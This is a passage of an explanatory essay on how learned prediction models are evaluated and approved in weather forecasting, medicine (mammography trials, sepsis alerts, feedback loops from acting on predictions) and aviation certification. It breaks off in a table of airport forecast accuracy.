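epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening trial* (2026) reports that the group screened with AI had 12% fewer interval cancers, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial tested whether screening with AI is worse by more than a margin fixed in advance, and found that it is not. It did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers, although some news coverage gave that impression. The rates imply only about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other, a difference of about 11 in a trial of more than 100,000 women.

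The rise in the share of cancers found at screening is statistically significant, but most of it comes from the software helping to find more cancers, not from fewer cancers appearing later. If the rate of interval cancers had stayed at 1.76, the extra detections alone would have raised the share from 74% to about 78%. Some of the extra tumours may have been growing too slowly to ever cause trouble, and finding those doesn't help women. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper from an expert panel, gives a more hopeful interpretation, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The next round of screening will help to settle this, because fewer cancers should turn up then if AI found dangerous ones early.

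Even with that doubt, this is a strong result for AI, because the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44% without any sign that they missed more cancers. The trial tested radiologists working with the software, which a silent trial can't do because it hides the software's output from them.

By the time such results arrive, the software may have changed. MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara, and its maker has since released version 2.1. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* describes a quick way to compare the two by running both on stored mammograms from women whose later history is known. The newer version gave the highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, against 87.1% for the older one. It did no better on interval cancers, which the radiologists had missed, giving the highest score to 44.5% of them, against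 45.0% for the older version.

Medical systems can be tested on stored cases, just as weather services run a new model on past storms. An archive can supply outcomes that took years to arrive, but it can't show whether the model copes with today's scanners. Google's evaluation of its mammography system in the UK's National Health Service therefore used both stored and live cases. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that on 115,973 stored mammograms with 39 months of follow-up, the system found 54% of cancers and the first radiologist found 44%. The system also flagged a quarter of the interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. The team then ran it at 12 sites without affecting care. This stage was too short to measure missed cancers, but after only 9,266 cases it showed that the live data differed enough from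 the archive for the system to need new thresholds.

### Approving upgrades in advance

Weather centres upgrade their models whenever they judge a new version ready, but the maker of a medical device may need a regulator's permission first, which discourages small improvements. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addresses this with predetermined change control plans, on which it issued final guidance in August 2025. In the plan, the manufacturer lists the changes it expects to make, explains how it will test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. After that, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new application, as long as they pass the tests in the plan.

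ECMWF's upgrade routine is looser, because its scientists decide whether to adopt a new version after seeing the results. A plan that required each new version to match the old one on squared error would have blocked version 2 of AIFS. In medicine, fixing the criteria in advance is probably still right, because it gives some protection against wishful thinking. A manufacturer has a commercial interest in releasing the new version, and outsiders don't see thousands of its results every day.

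The greater difference comes after the upgrade, when ECMWF routinely receives the outcome of every forecast, while a device manufacturer has to obtain outcomes from hospitals, which may not collect them. The FDA encourages manufacturers to monitor devices in use, and in September 2025 it asked for public comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real conditions, including how to detect a decline. Monitoring in practice is less developed than the advice. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of how health organisations oversee clinical AI models, found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt or retire these models.

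*Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* examines how many patients a model must misclassify before anyone can detect a drop in performance. The number is tolerable for sepsis. If an alert that used to catch 60% of cases now catches 50%, a hospital would need about 190 cases to have a good chance of noticing, and the alert would miss about 19 more of those patients than before. A hospital system as large as Michigan's sees 190 sepsis cases in under a month.

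Detecting a decline in accuracy is much harder in breast screening. Among 53,000 women, about the size of one group in MASAI, chance alone can move the number of interval cancers up or down by as much as 20%. A programme of that size could miss a sixth more cancers without staff being able to tell, even two years later. Staff would have to monitor measures that are available sooner, such as the share of women whom the software flags. A sudden change in that share would be a reason to investigate, but it wouldn't show whether the software had begun to miss more cancers.

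## What if acting on a prediction changes the outcome?

Even with plenty of cases, a hospital may be unable to tell whether a prediction was right, because its staff acted on it. Forecasting a storm doesn't affect whether it arrives, but when software flags a patient as high risk, doctors treat the patient, and if the treatment works, the predicted event doesn't happen.

In *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025), Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues point out that acting on a model's prediction is especially likely to change the outcome in intensive care, because hospitals use the models for that purpose.

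Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave this problem its usual name and a mathematical form. One of their examples is a bank that predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges a higher interest rate, which makes the borrower more likely to default. Developers normally choose a model's parameters, *θ*, to minimise the average error on data from a fixed source, *D*. Perdomo and colleagues replace *D* with *D*(*θ*), the cases and outcomes that arise when people act on the model with those parameters. The quantity to minimise is then the performative risk:

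PR(*θ*) = average of *ℓ*(*z*; *θ*) over cases *z* drawn from *D*(*θ*)

Here *ℓ* is the penalty for one case, such as the squared error. For a weather model, *D*(*θ*) does not depend on *θ*, so the performative risk is the ordinary average error.

### A useful model that looks bad

Suppose a model flags 100 patients as each having a 40% risk of septic shock, a dangerous fall in blood pressure caused by infection. The model is right, so 40 of them would go into shock without extra treatment. Doctors treat all 100, which halves the risk, and only 20 go into shock.

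The hospital has prevented 20 cases of shock, but its records show a predicted risk of 40% and an observed rate of 20%. The 20 patients in whom treatment prevented shock count as false alarms. If the hospital has another 900 unflagged patients with a 5% risk, the model's AUC is 0.70 when doctors ignore the alerts and 0.61 when they act on them.

Retraining on these records makes things worse. The new version will estimate such patients' risk at 20%. If doctors treat only patients above 30%, they will stop treating this group, and 40 in every 100 will go into shock. The version after that will estimate 40% again, and treatment will resume. Each version fits its training data but is wrong about the patients it is used for.

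Retraining can settle on a stable prediction if doctors respond gradually to predicted risk. Suppose they treat everyone at a predicted risk of 40%, half the patients at 20%, and so on in proportion. Successive versions of the model then predict 40%, 20%, 30%, 25% and so on, approaching about 27%. At that prediction, doctors treat two-thirds of the patients, and about 27% of all patients go into shock, as predicted. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, because retraining it on the data it produces gives the same model back. They proved that retraining converges to a stable model if outcomes are not too sensitive to changes in the model and the penalty is smooth and strongly convex (roughly, shaped like a bowl). Without these conditions, retraining may never converge, as with the 30% threshold.

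But the stable model, though perfectly calibrated, is worse for patients. About seven more people go into shock than under the original model, whose predictions were twice the observed rate. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) makes the same objection with a patient whose risk is 50% untreated and 10% treated. A stable score of 30% would prompt milder treatment than the untreated risk calls for.

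### A harmful model that looks good

Balcarcel and colleagues also describe the opposite case. In ECMO, a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The treatment is scarce and risky, so a hospital might offer it only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model trained on past records predicts a 9% chance of survival for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant, so they no longer get ECMO.

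Suppose 100 such patients arrive and none receive ECMO, which would have saved nine of them. All 100 die. The model's Brier score for this group improves from 0.082 to 0.008, because most of the original penalty came from the nine survivors. A model retrained on these outcomes will give such patients a 0% chance of survival. If ECMO then improves, nobody will find out that it could save more of them.

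The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, but the proof that honest forecasts get the best expected score assumes that the chance of rain, *q*, is fixed. If *q* depends on the forecast, a forecaster can also improve the score by making the outcome more certain. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose bias partly depends on the forecast. If the chance of heads is 70% plus a tenth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%, a forecast of 72.2% matches the resulting chance of heads. A forecast of 75% is too high, since heads then comes up 72.5% of the time, but it has a slightly better expected score because it makes the coin more predictable.

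A prediction can mislead doctors even when it causes no extra deaths. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* includes cases where the patient would have died anyway and the prediction changed only how they died. Because doctors didn't try the treatment, they didn't learn whether it would have worked.

### What the usual checks can miss

Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, worked out when a harmful model will pass the usual checks. They kept the setting deliberately simple, with one treatment, a yes-or-no outcome and a model that divides patients into two groups by a single feature. They assumed that:

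- before the model arrived, doctors treated everyone or no one
- afterwards, doctors treat only the group whose predicted probability is above a threshold
- the mix of patients stays the same

Their main example is radiotherapy for people with end-stage cancer. To spare patients needless side effects, a hospital gives it only to those whom the model expects to live longest, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the hospital is treating the wrong group. With invented numbers, the result might look like this:

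| Policy | Slow-growing: alive at six months | Fast-growing: alive at six months | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Treat only slow-growing tumours | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.71 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, and the AUC rises because the two groups have become easier to tell apart.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that if a treatment helps patients with good and poor prognoses alike, reserving it for those with a good prognosis never lowers the model's AUC. If everyone used to receive the treatment, the new policy also harms the patients who lose it. The result holds however accurate the model was on past data. In their simulations, some harmful policies raised the AUC by more than 0.1, and harm occurred even without extreme treatment effects.

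Only one group's treatment changes, so a rise in AUC means that the gap between the groups has widened. Whether that is good depends on which group changed:

| Who gets treatment now | Who got it before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good prognosis | Everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Patients with a good prognosis | No one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
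| Patients at high risk | No one | Harmful | Beneficial |

The radiotherapy example belongs in the first row and the septic shock example in the last. Van Amsterdam and colleagues offer the table for reviewing models that hospitals introduced without proper evaluation, and don't recommend it for judging new ones. The table also depends on the assumption that doctors treated either everyone or no one before the model was introduced, which will often be false.

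More surprisingly, they also show that if a model is calibrated before launch and stays calibrated once doctors use it to choose treatments, it has not improved any outcomes. Either doctors are treating the same patients as before, or the changes in treatment made no difference. In the septic shock example, the gap between 40% and 20% is the benefit. A weather service, by contrast, wants its forecasts to stay calibrated after launch, and they can still be very useful when they do.

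A poor score could therefore be a sign of success, and van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that this could help explain results such as the poor performance of Epic's first sepsis model at Michigan. That explanation is hard to believe in Epic's case. The model flagged 843 of the sepsis cases that occurred, or about a third. For it to have really caught half, its alerts would have had to prevent about 870 more cases in under a year, which is more than the number it flagged that still occurred.

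The result is also awkward for regulators because, according to van Amsterdam and colleagues, US and European guidance on monitoring medical AI focuses on predictive performance, which cannot reveal this kind of harm. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) had already called an early FDA proposal for updating models in use "potentially seriously flawed", because retraining on treated patients distorts the model.

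### Finding out what would have happened otherwise

A silent trial before launch, in which doctors don't see the model's predictions, prevents those predictions from changing outcomes. But it delays a model that may be useful, and its results go out of date as patients and care change. Doctors also still treat the patients they are worried about, so the trial measures risk under ordinary care, which may be well below the risk with no treatment.

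A randomised trial measures the effect of using the model directly. Van Amsterdam and colleagues favour a cluster trial, in which caregivers are randomly assigned to work with or without the model. Comparing the average outcomes of the two groups' patients then shows whether the model helped, regardless of how its AUC changed. If patients are randomised instead, a doctor who has learned from the alerts may treat the comparison patients differently too. Randomising patients is still possible, even in emergencies. *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that did so when there were too few ambulances for the patients who needed one. The trial randomised whether dispatchers saw a learned model's risk score for each patient.

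Trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date. Fosset, Pensier and colleagues argue in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* that conventional trials are poorly suited to evolving algorithms, and propose adaptive trials that run within routine care. They also suggest monitoring performance continuously and using warning signs to decide when a new trial is needed.

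Once a model is in use, a hospital can keep measuring its effect by withholding the output for a random fraction of patients. Suppose the model flags 1,000 patients like those in the septic shock example, the hospital hides the alert for 100 of them, and doctors give those 100 no extra treatment. About 40 of the 100 will go into shock, compared with about 180 of the other 900. The hospital learns that the risk without an alert is about 40%, give or take ten percentage points, and that the alerts roughly halve it. However, about 20 of the 100 would have avoided shock if doctors had seen their alerts.

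Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues calculated how many patients to hold out from receiving a risk score if developers also use those patients' data to retrain the model. Holding out more patients improves the next version for everyone but leaves more people without the score. They applied this to pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, where doctors use a risk score to decide who should take aspirin. Using partly synthetic data, they found that the best number to hold out of 400,000 pregnancies over five years was about 10,000 by one method and 13,000 by another, or around 3%. Their figures imply roughly 15 to 35 extra cases of pre-eclampsia among the 10,000 held out, compared with about 8,200 cases in the whole population.

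Small hospitals would find this much harder. Under one of the paper's simpler assumptions, the best number of pregnancies to hold out grows with the square root of the population, so a hospital with a hundredth as many pregnancies would have to hold out about a quarter of them. Hospitals would do better to share one held-out group.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues accept that withholding a score seems ethically doubtful, but argue that otherwise the score will get worse for everybody. Their argument is strongest while nobody is sure that the score helps. Once a hospital has good evidence that its alerts halve the rate of shock, it becomes hard to justify hiding them from anyone just to keep the model up to date.

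Patients have to be chosen at random. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, a study of hospital wards, shows why. It compared 1,409 patients whom clinicians reassessed or treated within 24 hours of an alert with about 1,500 whose alerts they did not act on. Cardiac arrests occurred in 1.06% of the first group (about 15 patients) and 2.07% of the second (about 31). The alerts may have helped, but clinicians may also have chosen not to intervene for some patients who were already dying, and patients whose hearts stopped before anyone could respond may have been counted in the second group. The study adjusted for differences between the groups, but only those it had measured.

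Causal estimation tries to recover the untreated risk from ordinary records. This is the risk that some models aim to predict in the first place. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) gives the example of TREWS, a sepsis alert that estimates a patient's chance of septic shock under standard care alone. A simple version of the method works as follows:

1. The 100 flagged patients include 60 severe cases, with an untreated risk of 50%, and 40 milder ones, with a risk of 25%. The average is 40%.
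2. Doctors treat 50 of the severe cases and 20 of the milder ones, leaving ten severe and 20 milder cases untreated.
3. Five patients in each untreated group go into shock. That is ten out of 30, or 33%, which is too low because doctors left mostly milder cases untreated.
4. The analyst counts each untreated severe case six times, since ten patients have to represent 60, and each milder one twice. The estimate is then (5 × 6 + 5 × 2)/100, or 40%.

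No patient goes without help for the sake of the measurement, but the method depends on strong assumptions. The records must contain everything that influenced both the doctors' choices and the outcome. If doctors also treated patients because they looked ill, and the records don't show this, the answer will be wrong. And if doctors treated every severe case, there would be no untreated severe cases to count six times. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023), by a team that includes FDA scientists, compares six ways of monitoring a model that predicts which patients will have to return to hospital. It finds that the choice of method and data affects how quickly a hospital notices a fault. *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction* (Schuler, Bhardwaj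 and Liu, 2020) concludes, more pessimistically, that evaluations without data from an actual intervention need strong assumptions, give only a best case, or measure nothing meaningful.

### How many systems have had a randomised trial?

Very few of the AI devices on the US market had a reported randomised trial when they were approved. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, examined 903 devices that the FDA had listed by August 2024. Clinical studies were reported for 505 of them, and only 12 of those studies were randomised, although the design was not stated for about half. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found six randomised trials among 691 devices.

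*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) linked only 34 of those devices to registered trials. Three had a main outcome that matters directly to patients, such as death or serious illness. The title probably overstates the gap, because the search relied on links in the FDA's summaries and so could miss trials that began after clearance.

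More trials appear in medical journals, which also cover systems not on the FDA's list. Han, Acosta and colleagues (2024), in *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, found 86 trials published between 2018 and November 2023, 70 of them with favourable results. But over half measured diagnostic performance, 63% took place at a single centre, and the typical trial had only 359 patients. Han and colleagues also warn that unfavourable trials may have gone unpublished. Only four of the 54 trials in a later review, *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, used the cluster design that van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend.

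The shortage matters less for some devices than for others. More than three-quarters of the devices on the FDA's list are for radiology, and software that looks for a tumour in an image doesn't change whether the tumour is there. Models that predict a patient's future need trials more. *Operationalization of Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Intensive Care Unit* (Berkhout, van Wijngaarden and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 1,263 studies of AI for intensive care. The most common outcome to predict was death. Only 25 studies put a model into a clinical setting, 15 of them to test its effectiveness, and none of the 25 was about predicting death. Models that predict death are the most likely to cause the kind of harm in the ECMO example, so it is somewhat reassuring that few seem to have reached patients.

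### Scoring a forecast and scoring a warning

Weather services avoid this problem when they score forecasts, but not when they try to measure how much good their warnings do. Suppose a service forecasts a four-metre storm surge for a town of 10,000 people, and 9,000 of them leave. The sea rises four metres and ten people drown. A tide gauge shows that the forecast was right, and it would have shown the same if everyone had stayed.

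The deaths are much harder to interpret. One in a hundred of those who stayed drowned, so if everyone had faced the same danger, about 100 people would have died without the evacuation and the warning saved about 90. It may have saved more if the people who left were mostly those living nearest the sea, or fewer if they were cautious people who would have found shelter anyway. The study of cardiac arrests had the same problem. The calculation of rain forecasts' value to a business avoided it only because the loss on an unprotected wet day was known.

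The US National Hurricane Center's record of track and intensity errors measures the accuracy of its forecasts, but provides almost no information about how many lives its warnings save. To measure that with a randomised trial, as a hospital might, the Center would have to withhold hurricane warnings from randomly chosen towns, which nobody would accept. It could more easily randomise a smaller choice, such as the wording of a message.

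Acting on a prediction can change the outcome in forecasting as well as in medicine. A forecast of a river's level can change the level if a dam operator releases water early because of it. The weather services' scoring method works for any quantity that people can't change between the prediction and the measurement, including some in medicine. Where people can change it, a hospital also needs to know what would have happened without the prediction, and the routine scoring of weather forecasts doesn't show how to find that out.

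## Can aviation accept a learned system on its record?

A hospital can switch off a bad sepsis alert after a few weeks and correct it, but a fault in the software that moves an aircraft's rudder may cause a crash before anyone can fix it. Aviation authorities therefore want most of their evidence before the aircraft carries passengers.

### How do authorities approve airborne software?

Engineers first work out what would happen if each function of the aircraft failed. They put the answer in one of five classes, from "catastrophic" to "no safety effect", and the class determines how rigorously the developers have to work, as the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* explains. (The FAA, or Federal Aviation Administration, certifies aircraft in the United States.) For large aircraft the scheme looks like this:

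| Effect of a failure | Usual limit per flight hour | Software level | Failure-free hours needed to show it | Time for one aircraft flying non-stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | A | 3 billion | 340,000 years |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | B | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | C | 300,000 | 34 years |
| Minor | 1 in 1,000 | D | 3,000 | 4 months |
| No safety effect | None | E | None | None |

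The last two columns apply the 3/*n* rule, by which *n* hours without a failure rule out only failure rates above 3/*n*.

The strictest limit is reasonable given the size of aircraft fleets. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that even if a critical system met this limit, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure from that system. Each aircraft has many critical systems.

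Engineers can show by calculation that parts which wear out meet these limits. If a pump fails once in 100,000 hours, two pumps that fail independently will both fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. Software fails because of design mistakes rather than wear. These mistakes are present from the first day, and particular combinations of inputs expose them. Littlewood and Strigini note that the one-in-a-billion requirement for airliners excludes software faults.

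Authorities instead assess how developers built the software. The usual standard, DO-178C, has 71 objectives at Level A and 26 at Level D, none of which requires a measured failure rate. Developers write requirements, trace each piece of code back to a requirement, have other people review the work, and test the code thoroughly.

This process doesn't prove that the software is free of faults. *Design for Validation* quotes Brian Perry, head of avionics at the UK's Civil Aviation Authority, admitting that the authority could not fully verify the software of the Airbus A320, the airliner that began civil aviation's dependence on flight-critical digital systems. The A320 later became one of the world's most common airliners, but the authority approved it before that record existed.

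### Why can't testing replace this?

Two papers from 1993 are still central to the argument. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a target of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight, slightly stricter than the one in the table. Software that just met this target would fail on average once in 10 billion hours, or about 1.14 million years of testing a single copy. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait for the first failure to 114 years.

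Fixing bugs along the way does not save enough time. Butler and Finelli looked at an experimental program whose chance of failing on each input fell from 98% to 0.08% as programmers removed bugs. A flight-control system that handles ten inputs a second would need to get that chance below three in a million billion. If the program kept improving at the same pace, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and the last would take about 340,000 years to find.

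Testing slows down like this because common faults show up first, leaving the rare ones. In a command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the expected time to the next failure was 1/22 of the total testing time so far after 40 failures, and 1/70 after 130. In some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

Littlewood and Strigini also worked out what a clean record should lead someone to believe. They used Bayesian statistics, which starts from a stated belief and updates it as evidence arrives. An observer who starts with no opinion, and sees *t*₀ hours without a failure, should give this probability to a further *t* hours without one:

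*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After 1,000 clean hours, there is an even chance of another 1,000. The chance of another billion is about one in a million.

The strong claim, that a good live record is enough to qualify a learned system, therefore fails for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, because nobody could collect the record in time. This is true of any system, learned or not. The record for a Level C function is much easier to collect. A hundred aircraft, each flying about 3,300 hours a year, would log 300,000 hours in 11 months. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case, and that a developer who merely follows a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

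### Could other evidence make up the difference?

The combined flying hours of a whole fleet can support a decision to keep using a system, but not the decision to introduce it, because the hours accumulate only once the system is in service. At that rate of flying, about 30,000 aircraft, roughly the number of airliners in the world, would take 30 years to fly three billion hours. They would all have to run the same unchanged software, with passengers on board throughout.

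An airline could avoid the danger by running a learned flight-control system in parallel with the existing software, giving it live inputs but no control of the aircraft. The airline would learn whether the new software fails or produces absurd commands. But the existing software would be flying, and each command changes the inputs that follow, so the test wouldn't show what would have happened if the learned system's commands had been carried out.

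Another reply is that assessors can use a Bayesian calculation to combine the test results with what they already know, such as whether the developers have a good history and sound methods. Littlewood and Strigini accept this in principle, but the prior belief would have to be very strong. In the simplest version of their formula, it counts like extra hours of testing without a failure. To expect a million hours before the next failure after testing for only 1,000, an assessor would have to start with a belief equivalent to 999,000 hours, so almost all the confidence would come from that belief rather than the test.

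A developer's history rarely justifies such a strong belief. If a method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and the assessor had no opinion beforehand, the chance that it will succeed again is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes out of ten, there is still a one-in-twelve chance that the next product falls short. The same problem affects aviation's current practice, because certification relies heavily on evidence about development. Conventional software isn't shown to meet the one-in-a-billion standard either, but a reviewer can trace each requirement to the lines of code that meet it, which isn't possible with a learned model.

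The most promising reply is to add an independent backup, but some inputs are hard for any program, which makes joint failures more common. If two programs each failed once in 1,000 inputs and their failures were unrelated, both would fail together once in a million. Suppose instead that both handle 99% of inputs perfectly and each fails independently on a tenth of the remaining 1%. Each still fails once in 1,000 inputs overall, but they fail together once in 10,000, a hundred times as often. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, found clear evidence that a second version improves reliability somewhat, but experiments show a much smaller gain than independence would give. Learned models may be no better, since the learned weather models that Zhang and colleagues tested tended to go wrong on the same record-breaking events.

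Bev Littlewood and John Rushby found a way round part of this problem. They pair a complex main system with a backup so simple that it might contain no faults at all. Assessors then ask how likely it is that the backup contains any fault, and pessimistically assume that a faulty backup fails whenever the main system does. If the main system fails once in 10,000 demands, and there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the backup is faulty, the chance that both fail on a given demand is at most

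1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 10 million

The two figures can be multiplied because whether the backup contains a fault does not depend on which input arrives. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes the calculation as pure arithmetic that any engineer can do. The hard part is justifying the backup's figure of one in 1,000, which calls for something close to a mathematical proof. A learned model could be the main system in such a pair, and about 30,000 demands without a failure would support its figure. It could hardly be the backup, because nobody could seriously claim that a large neural network is free of faults.

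This design suits functions with a simple safe action, such as levelling the wings. It helps less where the safe action itself takes judgement, as in a landing.

### What will regulators accept in 2026?

A March 2024 concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) covers systems that assist or work with people. EASA will initially accept learned components only at Level C and below if the model was trained on examples with known answers, or at Level D and below if it finds patterns without such answers. The developer must freeze the model before approval, so it cannot keep learning in service.

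Level C is also roughly where collecting a failure-free record becomes practical. EASA gives other reasons for setting the limit there: limited experience and the lack of accepted ways to meet some of its objectives at higher levels. The limit could therefore rise.

EASA is now turning its guidance into rules. On 10 November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal, applying the specifications to each part of aviation, would follow in 2026. EASA's (2026) summary of its work for a September conference lists the first proposal but not the second. In June EASA published a draft of its next concept paper, which extends the guidance to reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and to operations with no person present. Comments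 closed on 12 August. Manufacturers need not wait for this work to finish, because EASA already applies its concept papers to individual projects through special conditions.

The FAA has moved more cautiously towards general rules. Its existing regulations require a system to do its job without unacceptable hazards, and in its roadmap the FAA expects them to be adequate for models that stay fixed in service. The guidance on how to comply is inadequate because it relies on tracing requirements through to code, which doesn't work when the code is a network of thousands of fitted numbers. The FAA wants to gain experience first with drones, experimental aircraft and minor functions, one project at a time. Each retrained version would need its own safety case, which would limit how often a developer can update the model.

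The American position on certifying learned systems was still unsettled in the summer of 2026. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year project, describes uncertainty about how to certify them with confidence, including for flight control and collision avoidance.

Both regulators are counting on a joint industry standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. A committee began work on it in 2019. The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and in August 2025 the committee was aiming to publish in June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). In late October 2026 EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December. The draft the committee presented in 2025 goes no higher than Level C, the same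 limit as in EASA's guidance, and excludes models that learn in service.

According to one of the committee's slides, a deployed model is software, and is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. On the same slide, the committee equates safety in machine learning with "performance at thresholds and error acceptance". The first view is how aviation has always treated software. The second, which fits uneasily with it, is much closer to how a weather service treats a model.

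### What replaces the trail from requirement to code?

EASA's answer is "learning assurance", which extends evidence about development to the data and the training. It starts with the operational design domain, a precise statement of the conditions in which the learned component has to work. Suppose a company wants to use a camera to help pilots line up with a runway. The work might go as follows:

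1. The company restricts the system to daylight, visibility above five kilometres, paved runways and approach angles between two and four degrees.
2. It collects images that cover those conditions, including awkward combinations such as a low sun and a wet runway, and checks that the labels are right.
3. It trains the model, then measures its errors on images it has not used, and tests whether small disturbances such as a dirty lens upset it.
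4. It freezes the model, installs it and repeats the tests on the aircraft's own hardware.
5. In service, it monitors whether the inputs stay within the stated conditions and whether performance declines.

The second step is hard because it requires so many different images. If six conditions matter, and the company divides each into five ranges, there are 15,625 combinations. A hundred images of each would make about 1.6 million, and a hundred frames from the same approach provide little more evidence than one. EASA (2024) reported on a research project that examined whether data are representative and whether performance carries over to new cases and persists under disturbance.

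A stated domain would help outside aviation too. It would have recorded in advance that ECMWF's old learned models depended on the old analysis. But a stated domain covers only the conditions people think to list. The Toronto team whose kidney model failed on PNG images would have needed to list the file format. Checking inputs against the domain would also miss some failures. The model that Sun and colleagues trained without strong storms could start from a weak storm, well inside its domain, and still go wrong as the storm grew.

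EASA accepts that developers may not always be able to open the "black box", and asks them to reduce the remaining risk in other ways. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports, however, that the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, objects to systems that nobody can understand or track.

### Collision avoidance as a test case

In aviation, collision avoidance has come closest to the weather services' practice. Airliners carry a system called TCAS, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes dangerously near. Engineers wrote its rules around particular scenarios, but for its successor, ACAS X, they had a computer work out the best instruction for each situation. The FAA's roadmap cites this as machine learning already in use in aviation.

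The designers describe a situation, *s*, by quantities such as the height between the aircraft, how fast each is climbing and the seconds left until they pass. They give a near-collision a very large cost and an alert a small one. The computer then works backwards from the moment of passing, and calculates the expected cost of each possible instruction, *a*:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = immediate cost of *a* + average over next situations *s*′ of the lowest *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

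Suppose a collision carries a penalty of 1,000 and an alert carries a penalty of 1. If an alert would cut the chance of collision from 0.5% to 0.1%, the expected penalty is 5 without the alert and 2 with it, so the system alerts. If an alert would cut the chance from 0.1% to 0.02%, the expected penalty is 1 without it and 1.2 with it, so the system doesn't alert. The results go into a large table that the aircraft's computer uses in flight.

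ACAS X is a weaker precedent for learned systems than the FAA's label suggests. People wrote the model of how aircraft move and chose the penalties for bad outcomes, and a computer used these to calculate a lookup table. An engineer who doubts an entry in the table can recalculate it, but no one can check the fitted weights of a neural network that way.

Its evaluation is still instructive because it resembles a weather service's tests on past dates. Developers generated simulated encounters from recordings of real air traffic, ran both the new logic and TCAS on them, and compared the number of near-collisions and needless alerts under each. When the new logic behaved badly, they adjusted the penalties and ran the encounters again.

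Simulation avoids the need for three billion hours by skipping the uneventful ones. If a dangerous encounter happened once in 100,000 flight hours, a million simulated encounters would represent 100 billion hours of flying. That is enough to distinguish a system that fails to prevent 10% of would-be collisions from one that fails to prevent 8%. Butler and Finelli had allowed for a similar shortcut. They calculated that a system that normally receives one input a day could meet their target in about 16 months if tested at ten inputs a second, but they saw no such shortcut for flight control.

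Flight trials, in which real aircraft fly staged encounters, are too few to measure rare failures. But they can show whether the sensors track the other aircraft properly, and whether pilots understand the instructions and respond as modeled in the simulation.

The last point matters because the simulated count is only as good as the encounter model. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany, killing 71 people, after one crew followed a controller's instruction to descend despite a TCAS instruction to climb. A simulation in which every pilot obeys TCAS would count that encounter as a success. ECMWF can find out within days that its model is wrong about the atmosphere, but collisions are far too rare to correct an encounter model in the same way.

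### Forecasts that may be wrong one time in five

Aviation already relies on one kind of output for its statistical record, and it is the weather forecast. Annex 3 to the international convention on civil aviation, which the UN's International Civil Aviation Organization maintains, has long listed the accuracy that airlines and pilots would like from airport forecasts:

| Quantity | Desired accuracy | Share of cases |
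|---|---|---|
| Wind direction | Within 20 degrees | 80% |
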